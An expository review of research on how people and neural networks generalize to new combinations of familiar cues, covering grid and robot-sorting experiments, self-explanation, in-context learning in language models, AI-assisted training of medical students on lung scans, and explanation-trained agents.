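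A tester can't see this from the bank clerk's "hold" and "pass" answers alone. Asking the clerk to rate each payment's risk on a scale would make partial knowledge easier to detect.

### Why the standard networks failed

All the standard networks learned the practised cues, but only 11% of them generalised across the eight conditions, compared with 72% of people. Dekker and colleagues explain that many different solutions fit the practised cues, and that the networks had no bias towards the right one.

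The networks' design shows how this happens. Each network could move the pirate horizontally, vertically, outwards from the centre and around the centre. Each movement was a sum of contributions from the colour and the shape. The network could reach a place on the left by moving left, or by moving outwards and turning. Four movements with nine free numbers each make 36 unknowns, while the nine practised places give only 18 coordinates. A row and a column are therefore enough to determine the answer for someone who considers only horizontal and vertical positions, but not for these networks.

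The networks did at least as well as people on the diagonals of the grid, where 24 of 61 networks generalised and 21 of 61 people did. Dekker and colleagues write that people had the higher average score in all four conditions of the first experiment, but their table shows the reverse for the diagonals, where people averaged −381 and networks −95. They don't explain why the networks did better on the diagonals than on a row and a column.

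A modified network came closer to human behaviour. It had a gate on each connection between a feature and a movement, which opened if the two tended to change together from one trial to the next. For example, if only the colour changed and the treasure moved only sideways, the gate between colour and horizontal movement opened. With these gates, 52 of 63 networks generalised from the middle row and column of the grid, and 32 of 61 generalised from the diagonals.

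The modified network shows that a preference for linking things that change together is enough to produce results like these, but not that people have this preference. Dekker and colleagues note that people might instead link things that stay the same together, and that a task with only two features can't distinguish the two. The diagonals in the polar mapping were also harder for the model than for people, with only 8 of 56 networks generalising, compared with 39 of 56 people.

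### When people are told the rules

Dekker's participants had to discover what colour and shape meant. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) analysed an experiment in which people knew the component rules and had to apply them in new combinations.

On each trial, people received two stimuli in succession. Each stimulus combined coloured bars with a tone. The bars varied in colour and orientation, and the tone varied in pitch and in whether it was continuous. Each instruction combined a logical rule, a feature to attend to and a finger. For example, "both", "red" and "left middle" meant pressing with the left middle finger if both stimuli were red, and with the left index finger otherwise. Four logical rules, four features and four fingers gave 64 combinations.

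The 96 participants practised four of these combinations for half an hour, then did all 64 in a brain scanner. They got 87.7% right on the practised combinations and 84.2% on the new ones (guessing would give 25%). The 3.5-point difference was reliable (p = 0.003) but small.

Each of the twelve rules occurred in exactly one of the four practised combinations. This creates the same problem as a single diagonal of Dekker's grid. If "both", "red" and "left middle" always come together, someone who doesn't know the words can't tell from practice which of them refers to the finger. The practised examples didn't determine the correct responses to the new combinations, and people succeeded because they knew what each rule meant.

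Memory of the practised combinations gave people little help with the new ones. Of the 60 new combinations, 36 share two rules with one practised combination, and the other 24 share only one rule with any practised combination. People got 84.9% right on the 36 and 83.5% right on the 24, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points.

Unlike the opposite-answer twins among the Builders and Diggers, these twins rarely caused errors. Each practised combination was a set of written instructions that could come with 256 different pairs of stimuli, so no distinctive picture had a fixed answer for people to remember. Each combination also came up twice in the scanner, for three trials each time. The 84.2% figure therefore includes trials on which people had just used the combination, and accuracy on the first trial may have been lower.

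Ito and colleagues also trained simple networks on four combinations. The networks reached 94% on these and 29% on the new ones, barely above chance. Networks that had first learned the twelve rules one at a time got 58% of the new combinations right, and networks that had first learned rules in pairs got 87%, about the same as people. Adults already have years of experience with words like "red" and "both", so a fair comparison with a network has to account for what each had already learned.

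The brain scans offer some further evidence that people represented the rules separately. Ito and colleagues measured whether replacing one rule with another, such as "both" with "either", changed brain activity in the same way whatever the other two rules were. A score of 1 would mean the change was always in exactly the same direction. In the regions with reliable effects, the scores averaged 0.15 for features, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for fingers. These are far from 1, but noise in the scans would lower the scores even if the underlying changes were identical.

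### What a network has learned and what it has in front of it

A language model can learn a task through training, which changes its weights, the numerical settings that determine how it responds to any input. It can also learn from examples or instructions in its context, the text it is given, without changing its weights. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, found that the way a network learns a task strongly affects how well it handles new combinations.

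Russin and colleagues (2024) turned Dekker's grid into text, with cues such as "blue alligator" and places given as pairs of numbers. Transformers that learned the nine practised cues by changing their weights did badly on the other sixteen, even after learning all nine perfectly. The researchers then trained new networks on 12,000 grids with different arrangements of colours and animals. These networks could then use nine examples from an unfamiliar grid to fill in the rest without changing their weights. The researchers reported 480 correct answers out of 480 when the examples came one line at a time.

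The earlier grids had taught these networks to assume that each feature controls one axis, which is the assumption Dekker's participants needed for the diagonals. The networks may also have practised on as many as two fifths of all possible grids of this kind, since five colours and five animals allow only 5! × 5! × 2 = 28,800. For most of the unfamiliar test grids, they had probably seen several grids that differed only in the places of two colours or two animals. Copying answers from the most similar grid would still have produced some errors, and the networks made none.

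When Russin and colleagues shuffled the nine examples, the networks' accuracy fell to 23%. Shuffling removed no information, but all 12,000 practice grids had presented the examples one line at a time. The networks did better with that order because of their training, but people who prefer the same order could do so for a different reason.

Two language models without any special practice on grids, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, also did well:

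| Examples in the context | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, one line at a time | 94% | 96% |
| Grid, shuffled | 83% | 79% |
| Tilted grid, one line at a time | 24% | 0% |
| Tilted grid, shuffled | 24% | 1% |

The effect of order was not significant for GPT-3.5 on its own (p = 0.1). Both models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

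In the tilted grid, Russin and colleagues rotated the places by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both numbers. The effects of colour and animal are still added together, so the examples still determine the answers, although they describe this version as lacking a simple rule. Suppose a red elephant is at (5, 5), a blue elephant at (6, 6) and a red alligator at (6, 4). Going from red to blue adds 1 to both numbers, so a blue alligator must be at (7, 5). The models failed, probably because they treated each feature as controlling one number, an assumption that makes the diagonals solvable but is wrong for the tilted grid. When Russin and colleagues trained networks on tilted grids instead, those networks solved new tilted grids and failed on straight ones.

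Learning through weights does not always prevent recombination either. When Ito and colleagues trained a simple network on 60 of their 64 combinations instead of four, it got 96% right on the remaining four. The larger training set paired each rule with many different partners. A network that has learned only a few combinations may fail on new ones because its training was compatible with too many different solutions, and broader training may fix this.

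Having the examples in the context can also reduce how much a network retains. Russin and colleagues let networks learn a grid through both routes at once, but blocked some of them from using part of the context. The blocked networks made more errors while learning, so their weights changed more, and they later remembered the practised cues better when no examples were available. The networks with full access generalised better. A tester who teaches a language model a rule in its context should therefore decide in advance whether the explanation will stay there during the test. If it is removed, a failure may mean only that the model no longer has the rule.

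## Learners who explain and learners who are told

Instead of stating a rule, a teacher can ask learners to explain the examples. Psychologists call this self-explanation. Students who do this tend to learn more than students who reread the material or think aloud, especially when they later face problems that go beyond what they studied. If explaining leads people to use rules instead of remembering items, it should also help them with new combinations of familiar cues.

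### Two rules for eight robots

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 people eight alien robots, four of a type called "glorps" and four called "drents". Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so sorting by body shape was an easy rule to notice but was wrong for two robots. A less obvious rule, based on feet, had no exceptions. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but every glorp had pointed feet and every drent had flat ones. Colour did not predict type.

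Half of the participants typed an explanation of why each robot might be of its type, while the other half typed a description of the robot. Both groups had 50 seconds per robot and a sheet showing all eight. They then sorted eight robots that combined the familiar features in new ways, followed by eight with new foot shapes.

Williams and Lombrozo chose these robots so that different ways of sorting would give different answers. The table shows how many answers would agree with the foot rule if a person always sorted in the same way:

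| Robots in the test | Pointed or flat feet | Remembered foot shapes | Body shape | Resemblance to a studied robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 recombined, only the foot rule disagrees with the rest | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 recombined, only body shape disagrees with the rest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 recombined, only resemblance disagrees with the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 with new feet | 8 | no answer | 0 | 0 |

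People who sort by body shape and people who sort by resemblance both score two out of eight on the recombined robots. They make different mistakes, but a tester who recorded only the total could not tell them apart. On the robots with new feet, the most common scores were 0% and 100%, so a group average of 50% would not mean that people were guessing.

Williams and Lombrozo point out a weakness in the recombined robots. Each foot shape occurred on only one robot, so someone who remembered the eight shapes and their types could sort all the recombined robots correctly without noticing that some feet were pointed and others flat. Only the new feet distinguish these people from those who found the rule. The test needs new shapes because the rule concerns something that different shapes have in common, even though unfamiliar feature values usually make a test harder to interpret.

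### A better rule or more rules

Two further experiments replaced the description task. In the second, the comparison group said their thoughts aloud, and in the third they simply studied the robots for two minutes. The researchers told everyone in these two experiments to expect a sorting test. Williams (2013), in *The Subsumptive Constraints Account of why explaining "why?" helps learning*, gives the full results. The table counts what people said distinguished the two types:

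| Task | People | Foot rule | Body rule | Anything else, or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 75 | 26 (35%) | 14 (19%) | 35 (47%) |
| Describe | 75 | 6 (8%) | 40 (53%) | 29 (39%) |
| Explain | 120 | 48 (40%) | 29 (24%) | 43 (36%) |
| Think aloud | 120 | 16 (13%) | 39 (33%) | 65 (54%) |
| Explain | 60 | 17 (28%) | 9 (15%) | 34 (57%) |
| Study freely | 60 | 8 (13%) | 19 (32%) | 33 (55%) |

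In all three experiments, people who explained found the foot rule more often, and their sorting was consistent with what they said. In the second experiment, 51 of the 120 explainers correctly sorted at least seven of the eight robots with new feet, compared with 21 of the 120 people who thought aloud.

But these results are not good evidence that explaining leads people to switch from relying on individual items to using rules. In the first experiment, 40 explainers and 46 describers named one of the two rules, and nobody in either group reported sorting by resemblance. In the third, the counts were 26 and 27. The second was the only experiment in which more explainers than describers found some kind of rule (77 against 55). Explainers were consistently more likely than describers to find the better rule, although most of them still missed it.

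Part of the difference may also come from the comparison tasks. Someone typing "blue on the left, grey on the right, square body" has less time to look for a pattern. The share of learners who found the foot rule was 27 percentage points higher among those who explained than among those who described or thought aloud, but only 15 points higher than among those who studied freely. But 23 of the 60 people who studied freely said they had been trying to explain the robots' types, which would make the effect of explaining look smaller than it is.

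Williams and Lombrozo argue that an explanation shows how a case fits a general pattern, and that it is better if the pattern covers more cases. Looking for an explanation should therefore push people towards the rule with the fewest exceptions. In the second experiment, some people explained only the two robots that broke the body rule, and others explained two that followed it. The first group did somewhat better on the new feet (30 of 60 against 21 of 60), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Noticing the exceptions was not enough by itself. Of the 60 people who thought aloud about the two exceptions, only 8 named the foot rule, although 16 of the 25 whose answers the researchers recorded knew that the body rule had exceptions.

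### Thinking of a rule and judging one

In *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, Brockbank and Walker (2022) asked whether explaining helps people think of the right rule or recognise it once they have thought of it. Their 86 students saw eight fishing lures, each made of two stacked shapes, and learned which ones caught a fish. A lure caught a fish if its bottom shape was pointed. After each lure, half of the students explained the result and half described the lure.

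The explainers wrote down a correct rule much more often than the describers (51% against 19%). They also did better on eight new combinations of the same shapes, colours and dots, but the gap was smaller. All eight were sorted correctly by 54% of explainers and 30% of describers. Some describers could evidently use a rule they had not written down clearly enough to count. An answer such as "I used the lure's shape" was scored as incorrect. A tester who relies on what people write may therefore overestimate the benefit of explaining, because explainers have just practised putting reasons into words.

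These new lures have the same limitation as the recombined robots. A student who had learned only that triangles, diamonds and stars catch fish could sort all of them correctly. Brockbank and Walker accepted such a list as a correct rule, so their results show that explainers more often found which shapes mattered, but don't show that all explainers saw what those shapes had in common.

Both groups then rated several possible rules with the evidence in front of them, and their ratings were similar. A second experiment, with 164 students, left out the questions about their own rules. Explainers gave the correct rule an average of 81 out of 100, and describers gave it 85. Explaining seems to help people think of a good rule, but people who have not explained anything judge the rule just as favourably when they are shown it.

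### Rules that almost work

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should impair learning when the pattern has exceptions. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) tested this with 240 people who learned to sort ten vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could learn the types by memorising the ten colours. Each also had a feature suited to a cold or hot climate, such as heavy insulation or use on safaris.

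For half of the participants, every Dax suited the cold and every Kez suited the heat. For the rest, the researchers swapped the climate features of two vehicles in each round, one from each type. Someone in this second group who always followed the climate features would get eight out of ten, and only someone who used the colours could get a perfect score.

Participants sorted the vehicles repeatedly until they got all ten right or had completed 15 rounds. After each answer, they learned the vehicle's type. They then had seven seconds to study the vehicle while either explaining why it was that type or thinking aloud. With the misleading pattern, 52% of those who explained never reached a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. With the reliable pattern, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not significant.

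The test afterwards included recombined items, which paired a familiar colour with a familiar climate feature that pointed to the opposite type, such as a blue vehicle (Dax) with light insulation (Kez). Explainers followed the climate feature more often than people who had thought aloud, whichever pattern they had practised with. For people who had practised with the misleading pattern, this was the worse choice, since colour had always been right and climate only 80% of the time. For the others, both cues had always been right, so neither answer was a mistake, and their choices show which cue they preferred rather than whether they had learned the examples well.

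A second experiment found a similar effect with descriptions of ten people who rarely or often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted this behaviour either perfectly or with two exceptions. The comparison group expected to explain the behaviour later, so both groups had reason to think it had an explanation. Explaining made no difference when the patterns were perfect but led to more errors when they had exceptions. The extra errors were still present in the fifth and last round. They occurred mainly on the exceptions, although the evidence that explaining affected exceptions more than other cases was borderline (p = 0.054).

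A computer error destroyed almost all the recordings of what people said in these experiments, so Williams and colleagues couldn't check whether the people who made the most errors on exceptions were also the ones who talked about climate or age.

### A consistent answer from the wrong rule

A person who sorts by climate is using a rule compositionally, but the rule is wrong, like that of the bank clerk who misremembers "at least two signs" as "all three". The climate sorter's answers on the new items will be consistent, and she can give a reason for each. A tester would be wrong to take her errors as a sign of memorising, because she would have scored better if she had memorised the colours.

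Explaining could also lead the clerk to the wrong rule if the trainer asks her to explain the six practice payments without telling her a rule. "Any overseas account" fits all six as well as "at least two signs" does, so looking for the broadest pattern gives her no reason to prefer the correct rule. Because the overseas rule is simpler and she has heard of overseas fraud, she may well choose it and then get both withheld payments wrong.

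Learners' prior beliefs affect the rules they find by explaining. Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, showed some people robots with meaningful names, such as "indoor" and "outdoor", that might help explain why the robots had flat or pointed feet. Others saw nonsense names. People who both explained and saw meaningful names were the most likely to discover the pattern that fitted the names, and the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. They were no more likely than others to discover several patterns. A learner who finds one satisfying rule by explaining may therefore never notice a second rule that fits the same examples.

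The context model also predicts the clerk's two errors, so the tester can't tell from them alone whether she has the wrong rule or no rule. The tester can distinguish the two by varying details that no sensible rule would use, such as the payee's trade. If the clerk follows the account's location whatever the other details are, she has probably settled on the wrong rule. If her answer changes when a payment shares its incidental details with a practised one, she is more likely to be answering from memory. The tester could also ask her to state her rule, although Brockbank and Walker's describers show that people sometimes describe a good rule badly.

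### Whether explaining only raises attention

Explaining takes more effort than looking, so it may help only because people pay more attention. That would improve learning in general, not just the learning of rules. If so, learners who explain should also remember the items better, mention more of their features and cope better with exceptions.

The explainers' memory was no better. In the first robot experiment, people who described the robots were better at recognising those that followed the body rule. The later robot experiments found no reliable difference, and neither did Brockbank and Walker. These null results are weak evidence because the memory tests were short, with only eight items in the lure test, for example.

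Describers mentioned the robots' feet more often than explainers did, but explainers were more likely to write "pointy" or "flat" where describers wrote "triangle" or "L-shaped". In the first lure experiment, describers mentioned about 3.8 features per lure, compared with 1.1 for explainers. But explainers used about 0.5 general terms per lure, such as "round" for a circle, compared with 0.1 for describers. Explainers therefore don't seem to have noticed more features, but they described features in terms that could apply to other items.

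The results for the misleading vehicles are the strongest evidence against the attention account, since a general increase in attention should not make people do worse. A defender could reply that explaining used up the seven seconds in which people might have memorised a colour. Thinking aloud also takes time, but it leaves people free to repeat "the red one is a Dax" to themselves. Lost time would account for explainers' extra errors when they later classified single colours, but not for their fewer errors on single climate features, with both the reliable and the misleading pattern. Extra mental load should not help people find rules either. In the allergy task, having to remember digits made students less likely to find the rule.

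Extra effort may be part of the reason, but not all of it. People who explain seem to direct their effort more toward what the items have in common and less toward what is particular to each.

### Being told the rule

If explaining mainly helps people think of a rule, a learner who has heard the rule from a teacher should gain little from explaining it. Williams and colleagues predict that prompts to explain could have no effect after rich and effective instruction. Research on teaching doesn't fully support this prediction. Williams describes work by Rittle-Johnson (2006) in which children learning mathematics benefited from explaining even when they also received direct instruction, especially on new problems. He also cites an experiment by Brown and Kane (1988) in which preschoolers were more likely to transfer a solution to a similar problem if they had explained it themselves than if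 someone had explained it to them.

Brockbank and Walker also mention that people who already had the correct statistical procedure still did better on difficult problems if they explained the evidence. They suggest that explaining may matter more when it is hard to judge a rule against the evidence. Practice at explaining cases could help people see how a rule they already know applies to a case. But a new problem is not necessarily a new combination of familiar cues, so these results don't show whether explaining a stated rule helps people recombine cues.

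Telling has an advantage for tests on withheld combinations, because an explanation can settle the answer to a combination without showing it. If the bank's trainer uses only examples, the trainer can rule out "any overseas account" only by showing the clerk one of the two withheld payments, and the tester then can't use that payment. The trainer can instead say "an overseas account is not enough by itself" and leave both payments for the test.

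When one person learns a category and then teaches it to another, words and examples work about equally well if the teacher can use as many of either as they like. Words work better than examples when the teacher has to be brief, and students do best with both. These findings concern overall success, so a student could do well on new items that closely resemble the teacher's examples and still fail on combinations the teacher left out.

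Teachers can also choose examples that make the reusable parts easier to see. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, people built necklaces to teach "motifs" that a learner could later recombine into new necklaces. In an experiment with 151 participants, their necklaces were simpler than ones picked at random from all the necklaces containing the motifs. A simple necklace has fewer extra beads that a learner might mistake for part of the motif. This finding does not show how well learners later recombine the motifs.

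Olsson and Juslin's experiment with the poisonous insects comes closest to a direct comparison. Pupils who had written instructions showed no clear advantage on the withheld insects over their teachers, who had learned from feedback, though errors in the instructions may partly explain this. Ito's participants, who knew what each written rule meant, did almost as well on new combinations as on practised ones, but that experiment had no group that learned from examples alone.

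A fairer comparison would give one group a correct rule in words and another group enough examples to determine the same rule, then test both on practised combinations and on the same withheld ones. Suppose that students who heard the rule score 80% on both kinds of item, while students who saw examples score 95% on practised items and 80% on withheld ones. The withheld scores alone would not show that only the second group did worse on withheld items than on practised ones.

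## Novices trained by AI to read lung scans

Learners taught by an AI system can improve for reasons that have little to do with its explanations. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied AI training in lung cancer diagnosis. Early lung cancer can appear on a scan as a small spot called a nodule, but nodules can also be harmless.

In a field experiment, 336 medical students had AI support only during training, only while diagnosing later cases, both times or never. Students who trained without AI heard the same lecture as the others and also practised on ten cases. The AI showed those who trained with it where the nodule was, how likely it was to be malignant, and a list of diagnostic features, including the nodule's dimensions and volume. Students who had AI support while diagnosing later cases could follow it, so the evidence about learning comes from those who diagnosed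 them unaided.

Training with AI raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in the first study. In a second study, He and colleagues limited the AI to giving the nodule's location and the probability of malignancy. Students trained this way were 4.7 points more accurate on later unaided cases than students trained without AI. He and colleagues describe this effect as smaller than the one in the first study, but the accuracy gain in their results table is larger.

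These gains amount to three to five more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, beyond what the students gained from the lecture and practice. They are small partly because the comparison group was also trained.

No group in the second study saw the full list of features during training, so the two versions of AI training were never tested in the same experiment. The 1.5-point difference between them is not evidence that the list did harm. But the second study does show that AI training can improve novices' accuracy on new cases without naming any features, so the gain in the first study is not evidence that students used the features they were shown.

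### What location and probability can teach

Seeing where the nodules are could make students better at finding them. Suppose a student finds 70% of malignant nodules and correctly judges 80% of those she finds, so she diagnoses 56% of the cancers. If training raises the share she finds to 76%, she will diagnose 61%, even though she is no better at judging nodules. That is about as large as the gain in the second study. The gain would be smaller if the nodules in the test were easy to find.

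The probabilities could also help because, like the exact toxicities of the insects, they give more information than a yes-or-no verdict. A student who sees one nodule rated at 55% and another at 95% can look for what makes the second more suspicious. She may discover a useful feature by herself, or, with only ten cases to remember, she may just recall what the 95% nodule looked like and become suspicious of anything similar.

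He and colleagues also examined shared errors, meaning cases that several students get wrong. If two students each misjudge 30% of cases and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 9%. A higher figure means that their errors have a common cause, but doesn't identify it. Students who apply the same list of features, or who remember the same ten pictures, will tend to misjudge the same atypical nodules. Some scans are also hard for everyone. Shared errors matter in a hospital whatever their cause, because a second reader who makes the same mistakes as the first can't correct them.

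### Finding scans with new combinations

A tester could find out whether students use the taught features by looking at scans that combine those features in new ways. Readers who don't know the diagnoses would code every training and test scan for each feature. The tester would then list the pairs of feature values that occurred together in training scans and look for test scans with a pair not on that list.

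Looking for new pairs of feature values works better than looking for new configurations of all the features. Six yes-or-no features have 64 possible configurations, and ten training cases can include at most ten, so most later scans might count as new. The same features form 15 pairs, each with four combinations of values, which makes 60 combinations in all, and every training case covers 15 of them.

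Suppose the taught features include size and edge shape. Four of the ten training nodules are large and spiky, four are small and smooth, and two are small and spiky. A test scan showing a large, smooth nodule is then a recombined item.

Large, smooth nodules may also be harder to diagnose, whatever a student has practised on. The tester therefore needs comparison scans of equal difficulty, with the same share of malignant nodules. The tester could measure difficulty by testing other students who heard the lecture but had no practice cases. The students who practised without AI can't be used for this if they saw the same ten cases, because large, smooth nodules would be new to them too.

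The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Training | Scans with familiar pairs | Scans with a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture only | 60% | 60% |
| Lecture, cases, location and probability | 70% | 62% |
| Lecture, cases, location, probability and features | 70% | 69% |

In this example, the list of features helps students on scans with new pairs and makes no difference on scans with familiar ones. A test on randomly chosen scans would probably not show this. If one scan in ten had a new pair, the two AI-trained groups would score 69.2% and 69.9% overall.

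If both AI-trained groups instead scored 69% on the new pairs, students could evidently handle new combinations without the list, perhaps because they had worked out the features themselves. If both scored 62%, the list would not have measurably helped students with new combinations, perhaps because they had overlooked or forgotten the features.

Real diagnoses also depend on the tissue, not on a rule. A nodule with every warning sign can turn out to be benign, and a student who uses the features exactly as taught will get that case wrong. The tester should therefore score each answer twice, once against the diagnosis and once against the answer the taught features imply.

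The second score is possible only if the teaching specifies how the features combine. A student can't tell from a list such as "12 mm across, smooth edge" whether the smooth edge outweighs the size.

### Features that occur together

The designs used for imaginary animals and insects depend on the researcher being able to make any combination of features. With real scans, some combinations can't exist. A round nodule with diameter d has a volume of πd³/6, so one 6 mm across has a volume of about 113 mm³ and can't have the 905 mm³ volume of one 12 mm across. Dimensions and volume both appear in the list that He and colleagues used, so a tester would have to treat them as a single feature, size.

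Other combinations are possible but rare. If two features each occur in 20% of nodules and are independent, they occur together in 4%. There is a 66% chance that such a pair is missing from ten randomly chosen training cases, so it is easy to find pairs that the training left out. But an archive of 1,000 nodules will contain only about 40 scans suitable for testing a particular missing pair. If the two features tend to exclude each other and occur together in only 0.5% of nodules, the archive will contain about five.

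Those five patients may also be unusual in ways that nobody coded, such as having a rare disease or an old scar that distorts the nodule's shape. If students do badly on their scans, the tester can't tell whether the new combination or one of these uncoded differences was responsible. With so few scans, the tester is also unlikely to find good matches.

For reasonably common pairs, controlling the training cases is better than searching for gaps afterwards. Half of the students could practise on ten cases that include no large, smooth nodules, and the other half on ten that include no small, spiky ones. Both sets would still contain large, small, smooth and spiky nodules. All the students would then diagnose the same test scans, which would show the two withheld combinations. Each scan's combination would be new to one half of the students and familiar to the other, so the scan's difficulty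 could not explain a difference between the halves. Juslin and colleagues took the same precaution when they swapped the practised and withheld insects for some participants.

Artificial images might supply the rare pairs. AuntMinnieEurope's *New study shows how AI boosts radiologist perception training* describes a program by Borgbjerg and colleagues that inserts artificial nodules into chest X-rays, with settings the user chooses. A similar program could produce equal numbers of every possible combination, or pairs of scans that differ in one feature. However, an artificial nodule has no tissue to examine, so the correct answer could come only from the taught rule. An odd combination might also look fake, which would give students an extra cue.

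### Heat maps for butterflies, eyes and characters

Showing people where to look had also helped in an earlier study of images. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online workers to recognise five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina or three handwritten Chinese characters. Each person named the category of 20 teaching images and received feedback after each one. Some people were told only the correct name. Others also saw a heat map highlighting the parts of the image that a neural network had relied on to recognise the category. The maps had no words to explain what to notice in those parts.

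The researchers either chose the teaching images at random or used an algorithm to choose them. For the groups without heat maps, the algorithm looked for images that would rule out as many wrong ideas about the categories as possible. For the groups with heat maps, it also favoured typical images and maps with small, clear highlights. Average accuracy in the test was:

| Teaching | Butterflies | Retinas | Characters |
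|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, names only | 65% | 51% | 47% |
| Random images, names and heat maps | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Chosen images, names only | 65% | 65% | 52% |
| Chosen images, names and heat maps | 68% | 72% | 46% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because those groups differed only in the heat maps. The maps added about 12 points for retinas and characters but only two for butterflies, and that two-point gain could easily be chance with around 40 people in each group. In the last two rows, the choice of images differed as well as the feedback, so the maps may not explain all of the seven-point gain on retinas.

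The poor result for characters probably came from the choice of images. Everyone in that group saw the same sequence, and the fourth image showed the character they had just seen, written very differently. Most people got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the algorithm's measure of similarity was a poor match for which characters look alike to people. They replaced it with one based on people's judgements, and rated the clarity of the heat maps by hand. Accuracy rose to 65%, compared with 53% for a group taught with the new measure and names only.

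The test used 20 randomly chosen images that people had not seen, so the higher scores may come from better memory of similar teaching images rather than knowledge of the highlighted markings.

A recombination test has the same problem with butterflies as with nodules. One heat map highlights a band on a Viceroy's wings, and another highlights white spots on a Queen's. An edited photograph could show both markings on one butterfly, but nothing in the teaching would determine its species.

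Testing learners on new pairings of markings and background would give a clearer answer. If every Viceroy in the teaching images sat on a leaf and every Queen on a flower, the tester could show a Viceroy on a flower. A learner who had used the markings would still recognise it, but one who had relied on the whole picture might call it a Queen.

### Game strategies in words

AI systems can also teach rules in words, but results have been mixed. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) used a program that had learned to win at noughts and crosses and stored its strategy as explicit rules. They turned these rules into short texts and pictures. Since most adults know the game, participants played a disguised version in which they had to capture a whole island or three pieces of the same resource.

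In the program's rules, a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make two pairs at once, because the opponent can block only one, and leave the opponent with no pairs. To win in three moves, the player first makes a single pair. After the opponent's reply, the player must be in a position to use the two-move rule.

The main comparison involved 58 online workers who had scored near the average on a first test. All practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves and then learning which was right. Half also saw the program's explanations. This group did better than the other on positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028). On positions that needed three moves, the groups had started level, but those who saw explanations got worse afterwards (p = 0.005). Explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins.

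Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if people can take in the whole rule and using it is easier than solving the problem directly. The three-move rule has seven parts when written out in full, and they estimate that the online workers could handle about two. Their theory predicted that complex rules would do harm, but they based the estimate of two on what people wrote in the same experiment. Only a new experiment could show whether that estimate predicts which explanations will fail.

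The fall in performance suggests that the explanations affected how people played, but it is unclear in what way. People may have used only the first part of the three-move rule, or the long explanation may have tired or confused them. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by using positions in which several moves make a single pair but only one of them leads to a win. Someone who had learned only the first part of the rule would often make one of the wrong pairs, whereas someone who was merely confused would also choose moves that made no pair.

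People's descriptions of their play give little sign that they had learned the rules. In a separate group of online workers who saw explanations, two of 37 written answers about two-move wins described the strategy well, compared with one of 33 from workers who saw none. The difference was larger among university students, with nine of 23 answers describing it well with explanations and one of nine without, but only 13 students took part, four of them without explanations.

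The positions in the final test were rotated or flipped copies of those in the first test. These changes keep all the lines on the board intact, so the two tests were equally difficult and the researchers could compare scores before and after practice. But this design doesn't control which arrangements of pairs people saw during practice, so it can't separate new combinations from familiar ones.

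In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) replaced the handmade texts with explanations written by language models. The strategy this time was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing tests that split the candidates as evenly as possible. With eight equally likely candidates, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a one and seven split yields 0.54 bits. Each answer's score depended on how much information the chosen test would yield.

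After training on circuits, people solved five new problems about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The halving strategy works for all three. The analysis compared 58 people who had seen explanations with 25 who had not and found no significant difference on any kind of problem. Overall, people did better than random guessing, so the practice problems alone may have taught them enough. With so few people in the comparison group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from the explanations.

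Language models had rated this method's explanations higher than the handmade ones from the game experiment. A high rating from a language model is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people learn anything.

The pipe and list problems have the same structure as the circuit problems but look completely different. Memory of particular circuits probably couldn't explain success on them, but they don't test new combinations of familiar cues, because the cues themselves are new. Someone who could apply the halving strategy to any circuit might still fail to see that a blocked pipe plays the same role as a faulty gate.

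## Artificial agents trained to predict explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied AI systems as learners in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, whereas in the game and circuit experiments people learned from explanations that AI systems supplied. Their agents were neural networks that started with no knowledge of language and learned by trial and error which actions earned a reward.

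Each agent moved around a small room on a screen with four objects in it, and earned a point for walking onto the odd one out. During training, this object differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture. It might be a red striped triangle among three blue dotted squares. An agent could therefore earn every point by using any one of the three cues alone.

The test put each cue on a different object. One object might be a red dotted square, another a blue dotted triangle, and a third a blue striped square, while the fourth was an ordinary blue dotted square. The agent had not been trained to treat any of the three odd objects as correct, so its choice showed which cue it was using.

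One group of agents trained without explanations. Three other groups trained with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. Each group consisted of three training runs. The table shows how often agents chose the object that was odd in a given feature:

| Feature | Without explanations | With explanations naming this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
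| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, agents favoured colour, which seems to be an easy feature for such networks. In another version of the task, where the odd one out differed in only one feature, agents without explanations partly learned to use colour but hardly learned to use shape or texture.

Rewards in training never favoured one feature over another, so they can't explain why one group followed colour and another followed texture. The presence of extra text can't explain this either, because all three groups with explanations had the same kind of text, differing only in the feature it named. Three runs are too few to show how often training would fail, but the gaps of 40 to 71 percentage points are far larger than the variation between runs.

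### Predicting words without reading them

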